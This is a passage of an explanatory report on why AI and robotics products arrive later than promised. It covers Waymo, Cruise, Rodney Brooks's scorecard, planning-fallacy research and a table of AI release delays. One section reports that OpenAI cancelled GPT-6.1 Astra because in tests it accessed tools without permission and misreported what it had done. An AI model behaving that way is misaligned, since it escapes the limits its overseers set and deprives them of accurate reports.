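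Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until it lost its regulator's trust. In August 2023, days after the state let Cruise carry paying passengers around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet.

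The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and the service never returned. The claims mattered in addition to the car's behaviour because a company that needs permission for each expansion needs officials to believe what it tells them.

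### Permits, money and one city at a time

The California DMV first allowed companies to test and deploy cars without a driver in April 2018. As many as 58 companies have held a permit to test with a driver, but only three have received one to deploy without a driver. A company with a permit still needs approval to expand. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees passenger services, was handling a request covering Waymo's safety plan for its new vehicle, the Ojai, and for more of the state. The DMV had already approved the larger area, according to a letter from the CPUC (2026).

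Permits explain some of the delay but probably not most of it. Tesla did not need California's permits in Austin, but it still kept a safety operator in each car for about seven months. Regulation has also become more flexible. Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and any milder measure needed the company's agreement. Now it can restrict one type of road, as it did with Waymo's freeways, without stopping the rest of the service.

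Money has been a tighter limit. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025, and its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced another $16 billion. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, supplied $13 billion of that. Brooks puts Waymo's annualised revenue at around $350 million at the start of 2026.

The vehicle is only part of the cost. Tesla has priced its two-seat Cybercab at $29,990, but even a cheap robotaxi needs people to clean, charge and rescue it. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do without extra pay. Its cars also earn nothing when they drive empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the regulator's data to show that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had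 no passenger aboard. Miles rose 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell 3%.

Waymo repeats much of the work of launching its service in each city. It runs trials on closed courses and tests on public roads in phases, then admits a limited group of riders before opening to everyone. It opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026, after some riders had been using the service for weeks or months. In Las Vegas the service area was still only 24 square miles. Waymo has already begun preparing in Toronto, where the first riders should get access in 2028.

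These stages make announcements easy to misread. CleanTechnica's *$16 Billion for Waymo to Dominate the Robotaxi Market in the West* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it is "laying the groundwork" in over 20 more cities in 2026. A reader could mistake that for a promise of 20 openings.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his own dates on 1 January 2018, when most of the executives' deadlines were still ahead, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He used "no earlier than" (NET) years, "by" years, and the label "not in my lifetime" for anything he didn't expect before 2050. Once a date passes, he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

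| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | About 15 |
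| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere, even if only in part of a city | NET 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this |
| A major city closes an area to human drivers | NET 2027, by 2031 | None |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| The popular press says the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Wrong |
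| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Some people were offended that he expected electric cars to reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Electric cars made up under 8.5% of sales in 2025.

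In July 2026 Brooks declared seven more of his predictions settled before their dates, which left 19 open. One of the seven concerned when driverless taxis would operate in 50 cities. He had expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026, and couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo reached about 15, so it would have to more than triple. He will almost certainly be right that it won't get to 50 in 2027, but he underestimated how fast it would grow over the following few months.

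Some of his other marks are generous. He gives himself credit for the "next big thing" because everyone accepted large language models (LLMs) as that in 2023, though he admits he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. But the same post explains that LLMs are deep networks with many more layers. They are deep learning's greatest success, so it is odd to count them as its successor. His prediction about the press failed for the same reason, as deep learning was about to become much more famous.

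Brooks has also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment and might never happen. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that it began carrying the public in Austin that September and in Dallas in November. The service is small, and federal safety officials opened an investigation a day after the Austin launch.

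He is both well informed and an interested party. He has built robots for decades, and one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. His present company, Robust AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories. He compares them favourably with Waymo's cars because the robots need no remote operators. He would lose business if humanoid robots took over warehouse and factory work. His commercial interest doesn't make his evidence wrong, but it is a good reason to check his grades, especially since many of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, which slow progress can't prove wrong.

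### Is a car with remote help driverless?

Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis able to pick up and drop off anywhere would arrive no earlier than 2032 is the hardest to grade. He concedes that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but doesn't count it because people can intervene remotely. He also finds it less flexible than a human driver in choosing where to stop.

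For the 50-city prediction, he now counts services that use remote help. This doesn't make the prediction wrong, because Waymo is nowhere near 50 cities. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, it would probably be clearly wrong.

He has a reasonable argument for the strict definition. In 2018 "self-driving" meant that nobody would control the car after a passenger gave it a destination, and much of the business case depended on removing the driver's wages. A company that replaces drivers with remote staff has saved less than it promised. The power cut also showed that a fleet can stop when those staff are overwhelmed.

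A forecast of release is about what customers can use, and by that standard driverless taxis have arrived. Passengers reach their destination with nobody in the driver's seat. A remote worker may give instructions such as "turn left instead", but the car does the steering and braking.

This matters more if the cars need help often. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that they were believed to need it every few miles. The figures in Hubbard are far lower, at 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 204 miles. The count may leave out questions that workers answer while the car keeps moving, so the true rate of contact could be higher.

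Waymo recorded 161,824 of these stops in California in the third quarter. If each took five minutes of a worker's time, the total would be about 13,500 hours. Human drivers covering the same 33.3 million miles at 20 miles an hour would have needed about 1.7 million hours. Even if the real total for remote help were ten times as high, Waymo would have removed most of the driving labour. This rough estimate leaves out cleaners, mechanics and staff on standby. Even so, Brooks's strict definition seems more useful for judging how a fleet will cope in an emergency than for deciding whether driverless taxis exist.

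### Why physical products take longer

A driverless car that makes a mistake at 60 miles an hour may kill someone before its developer can fix the fault. Most bad answers from software hurt nobody, and the company can correct them after a customer complains. Developers of driverless cars therefore have to deal with many more rare cases before release, and regulators want proof that they have. Companies also have to build, park and charge each additional car.

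Once a physical product works, though, it can spread quickly. Waymo's weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 400,000 in February 2026, more than tripling each year. Brooks was also surprised by the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an average growth of 38% a year. Most of the delay in driverless taxis came before Waymo had a service it could repeat. Waymo's growth may not continue, since weekly rides in California in September 2026 were only about 8% above their April peak.

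Household robots have similarly succeeded only as a narrow product. Brooks's 55 million cleaning robots worked because cleaning a floor doesn't require hands and a small robot does no harm when it bumps into a chair. The general household robot, which would tidy, cook and look after people, has not arrived.

Many companies now hope to build household robots in human form. Brooks quotes the head of one as saying that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million homes. He found that, as of January 2026, the companies' robots had not demonstrated practical work, ran for only minutes on a battery, and needed a person to pick them up after a fall. The companies' plans for customers' homes all relied on a person controlling the robot remotely. This is much more help than Waymo's cars get, because the remote operator is doing the task.

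Safety is harder for a robot on two legs than for one on wheels. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't hold up an elderly person who is getting out of bed. Care for the elderly is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid at home.

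By July 2026 Brooks still knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. The homes in companies' videos were sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else in them. He therefore thinks even his own dates for a product, 2030 at the earliest, may be too early.

He competes with humanoid makers, but some of them told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same in December 2025. Kaan Dogrusoz, a former Apple engineer who runs Weave Robotics, said humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready. He compared them to the Newton, the handheld computer that Apple launched in 1993, 14 years before the iPhone.

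## How late do companies ship the products they announce?

Software companies rarely miss a date by as much as the carmakers did. They usually promise a product weeks or months ahead, and when they miss the date, they are mostly late by weeks or months. These promises concern release rather than capability. Psychologists and marketing researchers measured this kind of lateness long before chatbots existed, and they didn't choose their cases to make a point about AI.

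### The planning fallacy

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe five experiments on it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in.

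| What the students had to predict | Average prediction | Average time taken | Finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| The date if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| The date if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. Even the worst-case dates were too early for about half the students. But students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), and multiplying every best guess by 1.6 would have made the average correct.

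The second experiment covered ordinary tasks that 104 students meant to finish within the week. They expected school assignments to take 5.8 days, and the ones they finished took 10.7. For jobs such as fixing a bicycle, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 70–74% sure of their dates but met only about 40% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so they probably weren't just trying to look efficient.

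Deadlines mattered more than the students realised. Those with a deadline for their assignment had 12.9 days on average. They expected to need 5.9 days and took 11.0. About four-fifths met the deadline, but most finished later than they had predicted. If companies behave similarly, a date that a customer or partner can enforce is a better guide to when a product will ship than one that a manager hopes to meet.

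Buehler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud while they predicted. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how the work would go, 3% concerned what might go wrong and only 7% concerned earlier projects. When they recalled a project that had run late, they tended to blame outside causes that were unlikely to happen again. In the fourth experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the new prediction lost their optimistic bias. In the fifth, people overestimated how long someone else would take, and outsiders who add years to every company's promised date may make the same mistake.

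*Backward planning* notes that researchers have found people underestimating how long things will take in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, not only students' essays. But unlike a student writing a thesis, a company can hire more people or drop a feature to meet its date, and it has competitors and investors to impress. Some companies may also know their date is unrealistic when they announce it, in which case the delay isn't due to the planning fallacy, which is an honest mistake.

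### Late products and vaporware

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product made before customers can use it. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004) asked marketing executives in computer hardware, software and telecommunications about the last product each had preannounced. Of the 113 products, 80 (about 70%) were late. The late products missed their dates by an average of 9.3 weeks, with delays ranging from one week to a year. Averaged over all 113 products, the delay was about 6.6 weeks.

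Only 16% of the executives replied, and they were describing their own companies' failures, so the real record may be worse. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier count by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, in which 47% of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late.

Delays were longer for more innovative products and for products announced to answer or pre-empt a competitor. They were shorter where departments worked well together and where senior managers cared about the date. There was weaker evidence that market leaders, and companies whose partners could punish them, had shorter delays. The same executives reported both the delay and the quality of the teamwork, so a manager whose product was late may remember the teamwork as worse than it was.

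Products that would replace one the company already sold were later than other products. Wu and colleagues had expected companies to hurry these replacements, because customers stop buying the old product while they wait for the new one. They suggest that as the date approaches, managers become nervous about giving up a product that already sells well.

In a study of 101 companies that missed a launch date, also cited by Wu and colleagues, announcing the delay reduced the company's market value by 5.25% on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Investors had evidently believed the original dates, at least in part.

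Vaporware is an announced product that arrives very late or never. In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) asked whether companies that shipped software later than announced had made honest mistakes or had been trying to scare off competitors, and concluded that some had used the announcements deliberately. That is plausible, but dates alone can't show what a manager intended. A company racing a competitor has reason to bluff, but also to announce a real product before anyone has worked out how to build it. Either would produce the longer delays that Wu and colleagues found for competitive announcements.

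Theorists disagree about which companies gain from announcing a product untruthfully. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company that may do this to deter a rival from developing one. *Vaporware* (2008) challenges the usual view that the tactic suits dominant companies, because an early announcement also stops people buying the announcer's current product.

Suppose an announcement persuades ten of every 100 buyers to wait. A company with 80% of the market loses about eight sales and its rivals lose two, while a company with 10% loses one and its rivals lose nine. *Vaporware* therefore finds that bluffing benefits a company only if its share is small enough and its new product would be much better than its old one. This fits the finding of Bayus, Jain and Rao that smaller companies were more often over three months late, though smaller companies also have fewer engineers,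 which could explain the delays. Osborne Computer is the best-known company to be hurt by its own announcement. It described its next machine too early, ran out of cash as sales of its existing machines collapsed, and filed for bankruptcy.

This penalty is probably weaker for chatbots. Someone waiting for the next version of ChatGPT can keep paying the monthly subscription until it arrives, so OpenAI loses little by talking about it early.

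### Reference class forecasting

The students in the fourth experiment corrected their optimism by thinking about their past projects. Reference class forecasting turns this into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates the method with Kahneman's story about his team, which expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years and took eight. After the team made that estimate, one member recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and the others had needed at least seven years.

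Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames bad project forecasts on both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Reference class forecasting deals with both because it relies on the outcomes of comparable projects, whether or not the planner is sincere. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version, used by Flyvbjerg and others, that compares the predicted and actual costs of many projects. A forecaster can do the same with dates by finding the typical delay between promised and actual delivery and adding it to the next promised date.

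Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman's colleague could compare their team with other curriculum teams, but a new AI model might belong with earlier models from the same company, with all AI products or with all ambitious software, and each choice gives a different answer. A company can always say that its new project is unlike the old ones, just as Buehler's students explained away their late essays.

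### Thirteen AI promises

For each AI product below, the company or one of its leaders publicly gave a release date. If they gave a period instead, such as "this year", the delay starts at the end of that period.

| Product | Announced | Promised for | Released | What customers got | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store, OpenAI's shop for custom chatbots | 6 Nov 2023 | November 2023 | 10 Jan 2024 | A store for paying subscribers | 6 weeks |
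| Google's Gemini Ultra | 6 Dec 2023 | Early 2024 | 8 Feb 2024 | A model inside a $20-a-month subscription | None |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 13 Mar 2024 | 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | Clips of up to 20 seconds | None |
| ChatGPT's new voice mode (limited preview) | 13 May 2024 | "Coming weeks", later given as late June | 30 July 2024 | Access for a small group; most subscribers outside Europe waited until late September | 4 weeks |
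| Microsoft's Recall, a searchable record of a PC's screen | 20 May 2024 | 18 June 2024 | 25 Apr 2025 | A redesigned version, off by default | 10 months |
| Apple's new Siri | 10 June 2024 | Within a year | Not out by January 2026 | Nothing by then | Over 7 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 June 2024 | 2024 | 4 Nov 2024 | A model at four times the old Haiku's price | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | 20 June 2024 | 2024 | Never | Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 instead | Never shipped |
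| xAI's Grok 3 | 1 July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 Feb 2025 | A model for paying users first | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 20 Dec 2024 | End of January 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | A model for free and paying users | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 Feb 2025 | "Months" | 7 Aug 2025 | A system that switches between models | Too vague to score |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download | 31 Mar 2025 | "Coming months", with June as the target | 5 Aug 2025 | Two models | 5 weeks |
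| xAI's Grok 3.5 (limited preview) | 29 Apr 2025 | The following week | Never | Grok 4 in July 2025 instead | Never shipped |

Of the 12 promises precise enough to score, the companies kept four and missed eight. The median delay is about five and a half weeks, halfway between the delays of the open-weight model and the GPT Store. In January 2026 Apple and Google said the new Siri would use Google's Gemini models and arrive that year. Siri's exact delay does not affect the median because it was already much longer than five and a half weeks.

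Two-thirds of these products were late, which is close to the 70% that Wu and colleagues found, but the match may be a coincidence. These are well-known cases, and people remember a broken promise better than a product that shipped on time.

Measuring delays also misses some changes to the products, so a company that meets its date by delivering less still counts as a success. In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora making videos up to a minute long, but customers could only make clips of up to 20 seconds. Sam Altman promised free users unlimited chat with GPT-5 at its standard setting, but at launch they got ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model.

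When a promise is vague, the measured delay depends on which statement is treated as the deadline. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Sora would definitely come in 2024 and that it could be "a few months". OpenAI met the 2024 deadline but was probably about half a year late if "a few months" is used instead. Using revised dates can also hide delays. OpenAI said in June 2024 that the voice preview would come a month late, then met the new date, so a list that used the latest promise would show no delay.

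Some well-known delays don't belong in the table because the company never promised a date. For example, the early dates for DeepSeek V4 came from press reports based on unnamed sources. Leaked plans may be accurate, but they aren't public commitments by the company.

### Products that did not work, or had nowhere to run

Apple's new Siri features are the clearest case of a product that wasn't good enough to ship. Apple had shown Siri finding facts in a person's messages and taking actions across apps. In March 2025 the company said these features would take longer than it had thought. Craig Federighi, its software chief, later said the first design worked but not reliably enough, so his team had to rebuild it.

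This kind of failure is easy to underestimate because errors compound over multiple steps. If a request needs five steps and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). That is enough for a demonstration, where the presenter can choose and rehearse the request, but a phone owner would see about one request in four fail. For 99% of requests to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time, so the error rate per step would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, a factor of 25.

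GPT-5 had a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 Altman gave three reasons for the delay: combining OpenAI's technologies smoothly had been harder than expected, OpenAI could make the model much better than it had planned, and it wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. The second reason flatters the company but can still be true, since a company that keeps improving a model has to decide when to stop and sell it.

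Capacity problems usually lead to a partial release, in which a product has a release date but some people can't use it yet. OpenAI said the voice preview needed another month partly because its systems had to serve millions of people in real time. When Sora came out, so many people tried to join that OpenAI closed new sign-ups on the first day. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI had run out of graphics chips, so GPT-4.5 went first to customers on the $200-a-month plan.

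The shortage of computing power also leads companies to retire older products sooner. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this frees computing power for its newer models. Some users called the change painful. A forecaster who predicts when customers will have an ability should also consider how long they will keep it.

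### When the law stands in the way

Legal delays often affect only some of a product's customers. Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the European Union in June 2023, but the Irish data protection regulator said Google hadn't yet given it enough information about privacy. Bard launched there a month later. Americans had been able to use it since March, so the delay didn't affect them.

Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU in 2024, citing the bloc's new competition rules. The features reached EU iPhones about five months after American ones. No regulator had banned them, but Apple decided that the legal risk was too great. Anyone sorting delays by cause has to decide how much of such a delay to attribute to the law and how much to the company, and the company's own press release is weak evidence for that.

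### When the developer judges a product unsafe

A company may also have a working system and decide not to release it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A forecast of GPT-2's capability would therefore have come true nine months before a forecast of its full release.

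OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 had a shorter delay for a similar reason. In July Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. It came out less than a month later. OpenAI can add restrictions to a chatbot on its own servers after launch, so it makes sense to be more careful with a model that people download.

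Safety concerns can also lead a company to release a model in two versions. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety rules. It still began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

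Whether Astra was on time depends on what it was needed for. It came out in September for people who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but its strongest cyber abilities, though they existed, weren't on sale to most security researchers. One user quoted by TechRadar complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research and that none of the newer ones came close. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had restricted the newer models.

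OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more likely to give a misleading account of what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

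Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe into AI risks* (2026) notes that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to say then that its new model misleads people, so the safety explanation is fairly believable.

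Still, an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work is bad at its job as well as dangerous, just as an accountant who did the same would be. GPT-6.1 Astra could apparently do more without help than its predecessor, so in that sense capability was ahead of release. But it wasn't yet capable enough for a customer to leave it alone with a company's files.

OpenAI had planned to ship GPT-6.1 in October but instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of agents, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI gave it the same Critical rating for cybersecurity but still sold it to ordinary subscribers, with wider monitoring and stricter filters. A Critical rating therefore doesn't prevent a model's release, though it may limit which of the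 model's abilities customers can use.

Other companies say they have made similar decisions. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was speaking during an argument about whether the whole industry should slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as responsible. Saying a model was too powerful to release sounds better than saying it wasn't finished, and outsiders usually can't check which is true.

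Microsoft delayed Recall over a safety problem that was also an ordinary design mistake. The feature saved pictures of whatever was on a PC's screen. Security researchers showed before launch that other programs could read the saved record, and Microsoft withdrew the feature days before its release date.

### Releases that nobody promised

Companies announce many AI models on the day they release them, so a list of promised products leaves them out. OpenAI lists five product releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026, or about one every nine days. They were GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, the wider release of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Terra and a new image generator. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

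Counting those five surprise launches as on time would lower the share of late releases from eight in 12 to eight in 17, or 47%, and adding more surprise launches would lower it further. But outsiders can't tell whether a surprise launch was late, because the company announced no date beforehand. OpenAI, for example, may have meant to release GPT-6.1 Terra in August without saying so publicly.

The pace of releases has increased. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5. Version numbers are a marketing choice, so the shorter gaps don't prove that the technology is improving faster. But a cancelled model matters less to customers now than it would have in 2023, because another will probably follow within weeks.

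Frequent releases also make it easier to drop a promised model quietly. Anthropic never shipped Claude 3.5 Opus, and xAI never shipped Grok 3.5, but each later offered a better model under a new number. Google also shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in October 2026, and announced Gemini 4 instead. Most customers wanted a better model and didn't care what it was called, so a grader could fairly treat the successor as a late delivery. Counted that way, Claude was about five months late and Grok about two, and the table's median stays the same.

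So the table can help someone judge what to expect after a company promises a date, but it can't be used to work out what share of AI products are late. Surprise launches are irrelevant to the first use because they had no promised date.

### Correcting a six-month promise

If a company says an AI product will be out in six months, the simplest correction is to add the median delay of five and a half weeks, which gives about 7.3 months.

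That assumes the delay doesn't depend on how far ahead the company made the promise, which seems unlikely. Another method divides the actual wait by the promised wait. OpenAI promised the open-weight model in about 91 days and took 127, a ratio of 1.4. The median ratio for the 12 promises is about 1.5, so a promised six months becomes nine. But short promises distort the ratio. Microsoft gave itself 29 days to release Recall and took 340, almost 12 times as long, and that ratio shouldn't be applied to a six-month promise.

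A third method uses only the five promises with deadlines between six months and a year away. Companies kept two of them (Sora and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Grok 3 was seven weeks late, Siri was over seven months late and Claude 3.5 Opus never appeared. The median delay is seven weeks, and adding it to a six-month schedule gives about 7.6 months.

| Method | A six-month promise becomes |
|---|---|
| Add the median delay of all 12 promises | 7.3 months |
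| Multiply by the median ratio of actual to promised wait | 9 months |
| Add the median delay of the five longer promises | 7.6 months |
| Add the average delay of the 113 products in Wu and colleagues' survey | 7.5 months |

Three of the four methods give about seven and a half months, which is a reasonable central guess, but the outcomes varied widely. Of the five longer promises, two were kept, one (Grok 3) was slightly late, and two were badly missed. Anyone planning around the product faces a real chance that it will arrive more than half a year late, or never arrive under the name the company used.

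If the cause of a delay is known, it should change the estimate. When computing power is short, some customers tend to get early access while others wait. When a product doesn't work reliably, the delay has no set limit, as Siri showed. Safety delays have ranged from a few weeks for the open-weight model to nine months for GPT-2, but there have been too few to say what length is typical. They could become more common as models get better at hacking and at acting on their own, and estimates based on the record from 2023 to 2025 would then be too optimistic.

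The correction also applies only to a company's promise to release a product it is already building. A product team that promises software in six months has usually seen at least a rough version of it. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, by contrast, concerns a capability nobody had when the company made the forecast. Todd's advice to read company leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" fits such forecasts better.

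## Do more capable models become useful and widely used at the same speed?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, believes that language models have been shipping on time but doing little for the people who buy them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that models keep getting more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

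The first half of this claim fits the survey and tournament record, and may even be too cautious. The second half is harder to check because Patel didn't name the forecasters or a measure of usefulness. He might have meant the time a worker saves, the software a team finishes, the number of firms using AI, or what customers pay for it, and these measures produce very different results.

### Programmers expected to save time and lost it

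A randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 gives some of the clearest evidence for a lag (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

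When the programmers were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI at all. Economists and machine learning experts, who knew the details of the trial, also forecast its result.

| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on working time | A job that takes 120 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter | 73 minutes |
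| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter | 74 minutes |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% shorter | 91 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 143 minutes |

The experts were far too optimistic, and the programmers still thought AI had saved them time even though it had slowed them down. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which employees estimate how much faster AI makes them, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

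But the trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. It also tested AI where the programmers needed it least. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but one of them asked people to write a very basic web server that had to pass visible tests.

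The result doesn't contradict METR's benchmark either. At the time, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a task about an hour long, and the jobs in the trial were about twice that length. An expert who took the benchmark literally would have expected the model to fail at many of those jobs.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. The range was 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning programmers and 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new recruits, so both ranges include no effect.

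METR thinks these estimates are too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours on his own. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

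The 24% saving that programmers expected in early 2025 falls within the later range for the returning group. They may have been right about what the tools would do but up to a year too early, though the data are too weak to confirm this.

### More code, but not many more releases

Saving time on code doesn't necessarily mean finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

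An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), the four weeks shrink to about 1.4. The release then takes 7.4 weeks, so the team can finish about 35% more releases in a year. Even if the coding took no time, the team could finish only 67% more.

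Counts of coding activity can also rise without anyone doing more useful work. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and that programmers may split one job into several smaller submissions. Download counts, by contrast, can miss useful work. A release that fixes a security hole may be very useful without attracting new users, and a company's internal software may have no public downloads.

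### Businesses are adopting AI gradually

The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, from late 2025 to the summer of 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years. This calculation describes the recent pace and is not a forecast, because new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar.

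A yes-or-no question can't show how much a firm uses AI. A business where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents.

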